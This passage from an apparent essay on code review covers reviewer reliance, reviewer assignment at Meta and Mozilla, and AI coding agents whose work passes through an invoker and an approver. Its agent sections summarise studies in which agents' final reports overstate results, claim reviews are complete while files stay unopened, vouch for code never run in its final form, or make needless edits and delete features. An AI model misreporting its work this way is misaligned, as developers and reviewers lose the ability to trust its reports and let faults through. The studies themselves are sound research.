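| Unusual case | A different kind | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

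The comment about an empty value made developers much more likely to find the second fault of that kind (p < .001). None of the other differences was significant. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli concluded that comments remind reviewers of faults they would otherwise overlook, and found no evidence that comments distract them.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is limited. Across the two programs, 27 of the 43 developers who saw a comment found the fault of a different kind, compared with 30 of the 42 who did not. By a rough calculation, this difference is compatible with anything from a drop of almost 30 percentage points to a rise of about 11, so the experiment rules out only a very large distraction.

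The auditors also received a different kind of information from the developers. They were given a colleague's verdict. The nearest equivalent in code review is an earlier reviewer's approval, which the developers in this experiment never saw. A comment that identifies a fault is different because it gives the next reviewer something to verify and a kind of mistake to look for.

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli cite a study by Thongtanunam and Hassan of tens of thousands of changes in two open-source projects where reviewers could see earlier votes. The share of reviewers who voted the same way as earlier ones was related to how prone a change was to defects, although other factors mattered more. Reviewers may have copied earlier votes, or they may have seen the same merits or problems themselves.

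### When several people could do the review

Reviewers may rely on one another as well as on the author, so Meta tested assigning one person when an author had asked a whole team for a review. In spring 2023 it randomly split 12,500 authors into two equal groups. In one group, changes sent only to a team stayed with the team. In the other, Meta's software also assigned one person to those changes, chosen at random from the three it ranked most suitable.

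*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* reports that the resulting 11.6% fall in time in review was statistically significant (p well below .01). Time in review includes the wait for a reviewer and the review itself, but not the time the author spends on revisions. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly (p = .37), so they did not appear to be rushing. One engineer worried that the assignments would take time away from other reviews, but the researchers found no significant delay for changes that already had a named reviewer. Meta then introduced the system for all changes that authors send only to a team.

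Meta divided the authors into groups at random, so we can be fairly confident that naming a reviewer caused the faster reviews. But the test measured speed, not faults, and a named reviewer may simply start sooner. We can't judge how many faults reviewers found from the unchanged viewing time, because people can search for just as long and still find less, as the circuit-board inspectors who followed a robot seem to have done.

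Kucera, Castelluccio and colleagues (2026), in *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, examined faults as well as speed in 66,318 changes to Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. About a third of these went only to a group at first, and 63% went only to named individuals. Mozilla later found that 25.6% of all the changes had caused a regression, meaning they broke something that used to work.

Kucera and colleagues found that the odds of a regression were 30% lower for changes sent to a group than for changes sent to individuals, after allowing for the size of the change, the author's experience and other factors. This is the opposite of what we would expect if groups diffused responsibility. A change with a 25.6% chance of causing a regression after an individual request would have about a 19% chance after a group request. Reviewers also accepted group requests about three and a half hours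 sooner, a difference that Kucera and colleagues consider negligible.

Changes averaged 1.16 completed reviews whether they went to a group or to individuals, and the number of reviewers had no significant association with regressions. Usually one member of the group picks up the request, and some teams then delete the group's name from it so that nobody else spends time on it. One person is then responsible for the review, much as at Meta.

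Kucera and colleagues think the explanation may lie in who does the review. A group member who volunteers probably has the time, interest or expertise. Authors who pick an individual reviewer may not know who is best qualified, and some may prefer a colleague who approves quickly.

The result could also arise because authors work more carefully when a whole team can see the change, or because they send different kinds of changes to groups. Mozilla, for example, advises newcomers to ask their mentors for a review. Kucera and colleagues checked several such explanations and found none that accounted for the difference, but they could not rule out differences between teams.

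The results from Meta and Mozilla are compatible. Meta's software chose from a shortlist of suitable people, while at Mozilla authors chose most of the individual reviewers. Reviews may start sooner when one person is clearly responsible, and may catch more faults when that person is well suited to the change. A company could test this by randomly assigning each change to a volunteer from a group, a reviewer chosen by the author or a reviewer chosen by software, and counting the regressions.

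## Who tests the change when an AI agent writes it

A reviewer who trusts the author's testing is at least trusting someone who wrote the code and could have run it. When an AI agent writes the change, there may be no such person, because the engineer who submits the pull request may have typed two sentences of instructions and read only the agent's closing report.

### The person in the middle

Suppose the engineer at the online shop gives the free-delivery job to an agent. The agent adds the rule, writes an automated test with a 60-euro order, runs it, and reports that free delivery works and all tests pass. The engineer reads the report, scrolls through the changed lines, finds them tidy and opens a pull request. A colleague reads the same lines and approves them. Once again, nobody has tried a 60-euro order with a 15-euro voucher.

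When an AI agent writes a change, there are three roles instead of two. The agent writes the change, the invoker requests it and may or may not read the result, and the approver decides whether it goes into production. An invoker who reads the code feels like a reviewer, and reviewers don't normally do the author's testing. The approver sees a colleague's name on the pull request and takes that colleague for the author, who would normally have run the program before asking for a review. As a result, neither person has tested the change, and the only tests are the agent's, on cases it chose.

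A human author who skips a test usually knows it, but an invoker who has read that all tests pass can sincerely believe the change is tested, and will tell the approver so. If the agent opens the pull request under its own account, the project's records may list the invoker as a reviewer, which makes agents' changes look more thoroughly reviewed than they are.

### Three chances to stop a fault

The escaped-fault model now starts from the agent's fault rate, *a*, and needs two miss rates, *m*₁ for the invoker and *m*₂ for the approver:

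*E* = *a* × *m*₁ × *m*₂.

Suppose the agent leaves 20 faults per 100 changes, twice as many as the human author in the earlier example.

| | Invoker catches | Approver catches | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check properly | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| Each relies on the other | 25% | 25% | 11.25 |
| Only the approver checks | none | 50% | 10 |

Two cursory checks can let through more faults than one careful check. If the approver's catch rate drops from 50% to 25% because they assume the invoker has already checked the change, the invoker has to catch a third of the faults to keep the share that gets through at half, since 0.75 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.5. If the invoker only skims the change and catches fewer than that, more faults get through than if the invoker had told the approver they hadn't checked it.

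The figure of 5 also assumes that the approver finds half of the faults the invoker missed, which is optimistic if both rely on the agent's report and tests. In the worst case, the approver finds only faults the invoker already found, and 10 escape even though each person catches half.

If a human author leaves 10 faults and a reviewer catches half, 5 also get through. On these numbers, the agent's changes are as safe as the human's only if both the invoker and the approver check them. But if the agent left 8 faults instead of 20, the approver alone would let only 4 through, and it would matter much less that the invoker had stopped checking.

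### How much agents test

Agents run tests often, at least on benchmarks, where researchers give them known software problems to solve. *To Run or Not to Run* (June 2026) found an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 records of agents repairing programs. The number ranged from 2 to 19 depending on the agent and the model behind it.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, November 2026) compares two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on three tasks that each model solved in all five attempts. Opus averaged 12.4, 6.6 and 9.2 test runs, and Sol averaged 3.4, 4.6 and 3.6. On one task, Opus finished by running all of the project's tests, while Sol stopped as soon as a single relevant test had passed. Both solved the problem, so fewer test runs do not necessarily mean worse work. But a single test can't reveal damage elsewhere in the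 program, and an invoker who sees only "tests pass" may not know whether the agent ran one test or all of them.

Changes made with agents come with tests more often than other changes of the same size in the same project. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. In that comparison, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high when it showed signs of an agent's involvement. In a project where 59.4% of the other pull requests change tests, that would mean about 71% of those with an agent. The difference barely shows in the overall figures, which were 60.1% with an agent and 59.4% without, probably because agents are more common in projects that test less.

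Milanese and colleagues could build and run 95 of the projects, and in those they found no difference in how much of the changed code the tests exercised. But all of these pull requests had passed whatever review the projects required, and developers worked on them alongside the agents. The developers may have asked for the tests, so the figures describe the joint work of developers and agents better than what agents do on their own.

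A test file may also check very little. A test that never compares the result with the expected one passes as long as nothing crashes. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files from agents' pull requests and concluded that counting test files substantially overstates how much they verify. This weakness may not be specific to agents. Milanese and colleagues compared newly added tests and found that those in the agent group were more likely than the others to contain some way of telling a right result from a wrong one.

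In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure verification more directly. They matched 1,454 agent-written pull requests with human-written ones from the same projects, and used a language model to judge whether each contained evidence that someone had checked the work. They expected to find more gaps in the agents' pull requests, but their results, published in October, showed fewer. However, the model agreed with human judges only 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of evidence, which was below the 80% they had required. For one kind of evidence, they used a fixed rule instead of the model, and the difference between agents and people was no longer clear once they allowed for the size of the change, linked issues and the presence of tests. They concluded that the measure partly reflected how well a pull request was presented, which could also impress a busy approver.

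None of these studies counted the faults that agents' changes caused after merging, which is the number the model needs. The nearest evidence is a 2026 study by He and colleagues, which Milanese and colleagues summarise. Projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, had a lasting rise in code complexity and in warnings from automated code analysis, compared with similar projects that didn't. These warnings flag possible problems, many of which never cause a failure. Together, the 2026 studies contradict the idea that agents don't bother to test, but they don't show whether an agent leaves 20 faults per 100 changes or 8.

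### Whether the agent's report is accurate

The invoker usually learns about the testing from the agent's final report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports from real working sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Many of these claims were about something other than testing.

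Yang and colleagues studied 339 such claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Only 6.2% misreported the result of a check, while 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, often after checks that the agent really had run. In one case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the service it was supposed to connect to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the program should start normally, but the program hung when the user tried it. The test mentioned in the free-delivery report is also real, but it does not support the claim that free delivery works.

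The 339 claims include only those that users noticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (May 2026), a study of 20,574 working sessions, has the same limit because it counts only problems that developers objected to. Inaccurate reports by the agent made up 22.58% of those problems. Such a study misses a false report when the invoker believes it and passes the change on.

Outright invention seems to be less common, at least on small tasks. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared agents' final messages with logs of the commands they had run. He looked for agents that claimed tests had passed without running any, didn't mention a destructive command they had run, or edited files and said almost nothing about it. In September, he reported that Google's Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code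 in 2 of 18. Most of the 14 combinations of model and software did none of them.

Agents do much worse when the task is long and tedious. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service before its release. Each set was small enough for every model to take in fully. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 80.4% claimed that the review was complete or did not mention the gap.

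Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The study shows that an agent can report confidently on poor work, but it doesn't show how often an author agent skips its tests, because none of the tasks involved writing a change.

Reports of failure seem more reliable than reports of success. *AgentSWE* (October 2026) had agents build and improve other agents. The records contradicted nine of the final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Six of the nine came from building tasks, and in four of those the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program worked on both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.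 An invoker could discover this by rerunning the tests on the final version.

### Whether an agent takes more care when someone will check

A human author may take more care because a colleague will judge the work, or less because a colleague will catch the mistakes. Neither reason obviously applies to an agent, which doesn't have to repair faults at night or lose face in front of the team. But language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them by rewarding successful work, so an agent could have picked up either tendency. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that such training makes models more sensitive to what a grader appears to reward. An agent trained this way might polish whatever a reviewer is likely to look at, much as a person tidies names for a reviewer who cares about them.

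The experiment that would settle the question for human authors would be easy to run on agents, because researchers could repeat the same task many times and mention a later review in only half of the runs. They could also tell the agent that a second agent was doing the same work. Searches for such experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none, only a few related studies.

In one of these, Smyth and colleagues ran six models 1,200 times on the same file reviews. In half of the runs, the main agent had to hand substantial parts of the work to subagents, which are further agents that it starts. In the other half, it was forbidden to do so. The agents covered more of the files when they had to delegate. Social loafing would have reduced coverage, but this was not a fair test of it, because the subagents could divide the files between them, whereas an author and a reviewer are supposed to examine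 the same change. Delegation also creates a new opportunity for misplaced trust. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", as an invoker does when passing on an agent's report.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (November 2026) shows how strongly agents respond to a checker's verdict. Researchers asked three Claude models to review and fix pull requests that were already correct. Working alone, Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 of 25 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in all 25, and Fable 5.1 in 20. In its other five runs, Fable 5.1 removed the feature altogether. When an external program checked the same pull requests and found nothing to fix, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. However, they were responding to a result they already had, which is different from working more or less carefully because they expect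 a later check.

The invoker can also influence how careful an agent is by choosing its effort setting. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.8 looked over its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest setting and 66.8% at the highest. It ran tests 4.7 times per task at the lowest setting and 5.4 times at the highest, a difference that could easily be chance. An invoker who chose a quick, cheap setting because a reviewer would check the change would be compensating for the review through the agent. The study can't show whether invokers do this, because the researchers chose the settings.

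Developers may also tell a model what to think about other safeguards. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude have their own. That passage is about whether to help with a risky request, not whether Claude can leave checking to others. Elsewhere, the constitution lists doing careful work even if no one will check it among the standards of a good professional. These are Anthropic's aims for Claude, and they don't show how it behaves. In Smyth and colleagues' September study, the three Claude models left files unopened in 53% to 75% of runs.

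### Who ends up with the work

Many users of coding agents want the agent to do the testing but intend to make the final decision themselves. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed 171 users in August and September about who should do various tasks.

| Task | Human alone or mainly | About equally | Agent alone or mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
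| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Implementing it and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |

In the most common pattern, a person decides whether the change is ready based on tests that the agent ran. That can work if the person has said in advance what the tests must show, as most respondents think a person should. It works badly if the person looks only at the agent's report. The last question combines writing the code with testing it, so respondents who wanted an agent to write the code and a person to test it had no way to say so. The respondents came from personal networks and LinkedIn, and most were from Germany, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

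Nearly all respondents agreed that developers must take responsibility for an agent's mistakes. But a developer can accept this in principle and still rely on the approver to find them.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, writes that in December 2025 he repeatedly heard about junior engineers who hand colleagues huge, untested pull requests from an AI tool and expect code review to deal with the rest. He calls this "a dereliction of duty as a software developer" because it moves the real work onto the reviewer.

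Willison asks for two kinds of proof that a change works. The person submitting it must have seen it work and should show the reviewer how, for instance by pasting in the commands and their output. The change should also include an automated test that fails if someone removes the new code. He recommends having the agent produce much of this evidence, since agents can run programs, take screenshots and write tests. But he argues that a person has to be accountable for the change, because a computer can't be.

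Reviewers report that much of this work does reach them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 pull requests that they considered largely AI-written. Since such pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen the number they had to review rise. One complained that it is unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

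Rahman and colleagues call it "reviewability debt" when a pull request looks finished but leaves the reviewer to work out what it is for, whether it works and who will maintain it. They also asked respondents to compare reviewing code that took a person real effort with reviewing code that came from a prompt. Of the 128 usable answers, 55 (43.0%) described debugging or validation that submitters had pushed onto reviewers, or frustration about it. The question was close to leading, and fewer than a quarter of all respondents made this complaint. Many of them review for open-source projects, where the submitter may be a stranger who never replies and is harder to question than a colleague at the same company.

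A larger group, 78 of the 128, said they were comfortable with AI-written code if the submitter understood it and could vouch for it. They objected to submitters who used AI without doing that work, which also leaves the submitter's assurance untested.

### The case for leaving the checking to review

A serious reply to Willison is that teams expected authors to test partly because writing took most of the time, and running the program once more added little. If an agent writes the change in five minutes, careful testing by the invoker may take longer than all the other work. It may then make sense to move the checking to the person who knows the system best. In the model, one approver who catches 75% of the agent's 20 faults does as well as an invoker and an approver who each catch half, because 5 faults remain in both cases. The invoker can then skip the check without being negligent, provided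 that the approver knows this and has time to do the extra work.

In May, Willison (2026) admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that he no longer reads every line his agents write, even for production software. He compares this to using a service built by another team in a large company, where he would read the documentation, try the service and look at the code only if something went wrong. This doesn't quite contradict what he wrote in December, because trying a program and reading its code are different checks, and he still wants evidence that someone has used the software. But the comparison makes him uneasy, because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to protect, and each success without close checking makes it easier to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

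The reply has two weak points. Agents have made code easier to test as well as to write, as Willison points out, so the invoker has less excuse for skipping the test. Like a human author, the invoker is usually better placed to test than the approver, and can tell the agent in one sentence to try a voucher. Challenging a doubtful claim isn't very much work either. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, resolving a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and less than six minutes of recorded agent time, not counting the user's own reading and thinking.

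The other weak point is **the approver's time**, which does not grow when agents write more. Suppose an approver has ten hours a week for ten changes, and each hour spent on a change halves the share of faults missed. At 20 faults per 100 changes, those ten changes contain two faults, and the approver misses one. If agents triple the number of changes, the approver has 20 minutes for each and misses 79% of the faults instead of half, or almost five of the six faults in the 30 changes. Giving every change an hour again would take another 20 hours of checking a week, which the invokers could do with the time the agents have freed for them.

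## Whether reviewers look harder at changes written by an AI agent

A reviewer who expects an author to be careless has good reason to look harder. Marold's participants did so in the monitoring task when they heard that their partner might slack off. If reviewers see an AI agent the same way, their extra effort should make up for at least some of the faults it leaves.

If an agent leaves twice as many faults as a human author, the reviewer has to halve the share they miss to let no more faults through. A reviewer who normally catches 50% would need to catch 75%, and one who normally catches 80% would need to catch 90%.

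A reviewer can distrust an AI agent's change without spending longer on it, or spend longer on it without finding more faults. Surveys mostly measure distrust, experiments measure judgments and reading time, and project records show who commented and who approved. Hardly any of this evidence shows how many faults reviewers found.

### Polish against scepticism

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a reviewer might not look harder at a change written by an AI agent. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gathered articles, blog posts and Reddit threads in which programmers discuss code review. A language model labelled the arguments in a random sample of 3,100 of them, and the researchers then turned the labels, largely by hand, into a theory of how coding agents affect review.

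In the theory, reviewers check a change less closely when the code is polished and more closely when they are sceptical of the agent. Agents write clean, conventional code, and one practitioner warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Another treated agents' pull requests like "code from a junior dev who's super confident, but only moderately competent", and read every line. Polish also makes reviewers less sceptical, while seeing an agent's output vary between runs makes them more sceptical.

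Tidy code from a person is some evidence of care, because an engineer who chooses names carefully has often written tests carefully too. An agent may write tidy code whether or not it has considered the cases the code must handle, so tidiness is much weaker evidence of care in an agent's code. A reviewer who gives it the same weight will trust the agent too much.

The theory is untested. It draws on arguments people make in public, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that language models may have written some of them. But it offers one reason why a study might find that reviewers treat agents' changes like anyone else's. Polish and scepticism may both have little effect, or they may both have strong effects that cancel out.

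### What reviewers say they do

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) seems to draw on the same survey in which practitioners complained about unfair review work. The 239 respondents answered matching questions about pull requests from people and pull requests that an AI system had mostly written. On first seeing them, 64.9% trusted the AI-written ones less, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more.

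| What respondents said | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often justifies approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They block a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They approve such a change and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
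| They run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Unclear ownership makes them pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents used tests more for AI-written changes but were less willing to approve those changes on the basis of tests. These answers can be consistent, because running an agent's tests is useful if the reviewer also asks which cases they leave out. Asking this would be a sensible correction to the habit of being satisfied that a test file exists, which some of Spadini and colleagues' interviewees admitted to.

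Respondents described checking AI-written changes differently, but not more. They named about as many ways of verifying difficult logic in AI-written pull requests (2.90 on average) as in human-written ones (3.03). They also ranked eight review activities from most to least time-consuming. Running the code rose from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones, and working out the intent from the description fell from 2.98 to 4.01. The ranks don't show whether the whole review took longer, because they only compare activities with each other.

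When it is unclear who owns a change, the reviewer loses the person whose testing they would normally rely on. Respondents judged AI-written changes more by the expertise of the person who prompted the AI (57.5%) than by the tool's reputation (32.3%). Yet only 50.0% would ask that person to clarify difficult logic, compared with 70.9% who would ask a human author. They may doubt that the person who prompted the AI could explain it.

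These answers are good evidence that reviewers distrust AI-written code, but weaker evidence that they review it differently. People who are asked the same question about people and about AI can easily guess that the researchers are interested in a difference. About half chose an option saying that they scrutinised AI-written code more strictly, but the questionnaire offered no such option for human-written code. Rahman and colleagues did let respondents say that nothing changed, and many did, but the study relied on their own accounts and did not observe them reviewing code.

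### What changes when only the label changes

Researchers can show people the same code under different labels, which holds polish constant and varies only the reader's attitude to the author. A label can matter a good deal because people often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote the code. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 28 developers in a 2024 laboratory study were unreliable at recognising machine-written code without help.

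In an experiment that appears to be by Tang and colleagues, participants checked and repaired code written by the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, and some of them knew where the code came from. Rahman and colleagues report that this knowledge increased some kinds of checking and improved performance. The result supports compensation more directly than most, but the participants were repairing the code themselves instead of deciding whether to approve someone else's.

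Huang and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes and brain activity of 37 students who reviewed pull requests supposedly written by a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted slightly fewer of those labeled as machine-written. The supposed machine was an automated repair tool from before the era of language models.

Singh and colleagues gave 385 developers a proposed code revision, varying its complexity and whether it was labelled as written by a person or an AI. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the label had no statistically supported effect on which revisions the developers accepted, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers may therefore let more faults through if agents submit complicated changes, even when they know that an AI wrote the code.

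Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before October 2021, and the researchers had planted faults in it. Some passages carried a label attributing them to a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, along with the supposed prompt. Each of these passages appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

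Participants looked longer at labelled code, except in very short passages. They spent about 5 seconds more on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds more (60%) on a harder 25-line passage. One participant said that a person who writes strangely complex code probably has a reason, but that the same code from an AI just looks strange.

Khojah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reviewers read the labelled code no more thoroughly, although many said that they had. They base this on how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest detailed reading, and the jumps were about the same length with and without the label.

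That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. A reviewer who looks at a line for longer may be thinking harder about it, and Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. They did not count the faults their own participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Some of it may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which appeared only in the label. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their reviews.

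Extra review time, even if well spent, might not make up for an agent leaving more faults than a person would. In the earlier total-effort example, each additional hour of care halved the share of faults the reviewer missed. On that assumption, a reviewer who normally misses 50% would miss 33% after spending 60% longer. That would be enough if the agent left one and a half times as many faults as a person, but not if it left twice as many.

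What reviewers look for also matters. Participants who trusted AI less tended to look for logical errors, while those who trusted it more tended to look for poor style. One test manager expected people to make more logical errors than AI does, and paid little attention to labelled code unless there was spare time. A reviewer with that expectation could spend a long time on the free-delivery change and improve its names without considering vouchers.

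**Lower marks without closer review.** In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the fictional author was an entry-level or a principal engineer, and whether the description said the author had used AI.

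The AI disclosure made no detectable difference to how engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. Engineers did rate identical code 0.15 standard deviations higher, and its author's competence 0.18 higher, when they thought a principal engineer had written it. But they left no more comments for the junior author, so their lower opinion did not visibly lead to a closer review.

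Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues compare this with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. That penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. As AI use becomes normal, a label may therefore stop prompting suspicion. It also becomes less useful, because a label on nearly every change gives reviewers no reason to look harder at any particular one.

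The Microsoft result may not carry over to agents, because the disclosure described AI as a tool and left a named engineer responsible. Reviewers could still assume that this engineer had tested the code. Some participants may also have overlooked the disclosure. In the optional written feedback, 28 of 238 responses about code with the AI disclosure mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 about code without it.

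Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested whether people change their choice between two security fixes after being told who wrote each one. Participants saw a security weakness and chose between two possible fixes. The researchers then told them that a person had written one fix and a language model the other, and let them choose again. Language models had actually written both.

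In 372 decisions by 79 Master's students and 14 professionals, participants abandoned their first choice 17.2% of the time when told that a language model had written it, and 6.5% of the time when told that a person had. The difference came entirely from the students. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases in each condition, too small a sample to rule out a substantial effect.

Switching to another fix is a poor substitute for checking the code. The students who switched away from the supposed AI fix had learned nothing new about the code, and the alternative was just as likely to contain a mistake. A reviewer who is sceptical of agents could similarly reject an agent's sound change and then approve a faulty one from a colleague.

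Labels changed what students accepted in the experiments by Huang and Iannone, but had no detectable effect on working developers' verdicts or ratings in those by Singh, Butler and Iannone. The extra reading time in the eye-tracking experiment is the main sign that practitioners respond to a label at all. Professionals may judge code more on its merits, or they may have grown used to AI. Neither explanation suggests that they would compensate much for a careless agent.

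### What project records show

Reviewers on real projects have deadlines, know some of the authors and may have to deal with the consequences of what they approve. Project records also cover many more changes than any experiment, but the same records can support opposite conclusions.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects. But in the subset of those projects that also had human-written pull requests in the dataset, agents' work was slightly more likely to be reviewed, with no recorded review for 28.9% of agents' pull requests and 34.5% of human-written ones.

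The figures imply that about 74% of agents' pull requests in the remaining projects had no recorded review. The overall figure of 61.4% therefore reflects which projects the agents worked on and doesn't show that a given team neglects agents' changes.

Duma and colleagues counted review by another AI system as review, so their figures for shared projects don't show that people looked harder at agents' changes either. A person took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

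Of the comments people wrote on agents' pull requests, 25.9% were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of those on human-written ones. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failed check may not have read the code. People wrote about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human-written one, not counting instructions to AI tools or commands to other automated services.

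Fewer comments can also mean fewer problems, and some of the comments counted are only "thanks" or "done". Duma and colleagues could not detect a reviewer who read a change carefully and approved it without commenting. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Agarwal and colleagues examined 2,860 projects that had both human-written and agent-written pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to around the rate for human-written pull requests, which was about 14%. Many teams seem to have merged agents' work without review at first and later started reviewing it.

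Teams that still skipped some reviews merged 69% of agents' test changes without review, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised code and 25% of bug fixes. They may consider test changes harmless because customers never run them. But reviewers may later rely on those tests to judge other changes, so an unreviewed weak test can make several reviews less reliable.

The researchers also recorded who took part in each pull request. The next table shows averages across projects for the whole period. The shares without human review are higher than the latest rates because they include the early months.

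| People who took part | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the invoker or author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agents' pull requests receive more independent review than human-written ones only if the person who invoked the agent can count as an independent reviewer. When the agent is treated as the author, that person can count, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had an independent human reviewer, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. The share for agents' pull requests drops to 25.4% when the agent is treated as a tool and the person who invoked it as the author.

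An invoker is better placed to catch faults than an author and worse placed than an independent reviewer. An invoker who hasn't written the code may notice mistakes that its writer would miss. But one who forgot about vouchers when instructing the agent will probably forget them again when reading the result. A colleague with different experience is more likely to think of them, and most of the agents' pull requests had no such reviewer.

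Projects also merged agents' changes faster. In early 2026, the median time to merge was two to three hours for agents' changes and about eight hours for human-written ones. In May 2025, the medians were roughly 20 minutes and five hours, so the ratio has shrunk but the gap is still about five hours. A quick merge may mean that the change was simple or that the person who invoked the agent was waiting to merge it, so speed alone is weak evidence of a careless review.

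### Habituation or earned trust

A team can start to review every agent change while each reviewer becomes less strict. Losing scrutiny through repeated exposure to similar work is called **habituation**. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for it among 400 people in the AIDev dataset who had each reviewed at least 10 agent pull requests. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews during about seven months of 2025.

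The researchers put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved the change in 27.9% of reviews in the earliest tenth and 42.4% in the latest. Comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

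In January, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same projects (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, they approved agents' pull requests about 10 percentage points more often than people's, because the approval rate had risen for agents and fallen for people. Agents' later changes weren't noticeably smaller, so a drop in size doesn't explain the rise in their approval rate.

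Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains why reviewers approved more and commented less. They argue that a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, such a reviewer would also write fewer comments if the changes had fewer problems.

These explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose, as a simplified example, that 80 of every 100 agent pull requests contain a fault. The reviewer notices the fault in 90% of those, leaves one comment on each of these 72, and approves the other 28, eight of which are faulty. Later, the approval rate rises from 28% to 42%.

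| | Faulty pull requests | Faults noticed | Pull requests approved | Faulty ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | 72 | 28 | 8 |
| Later, if the agent improved | 64 | 58 | 42 | 6 |
| Later, if the reviewer relaxed | 80 | 58 | 42 | 22 |

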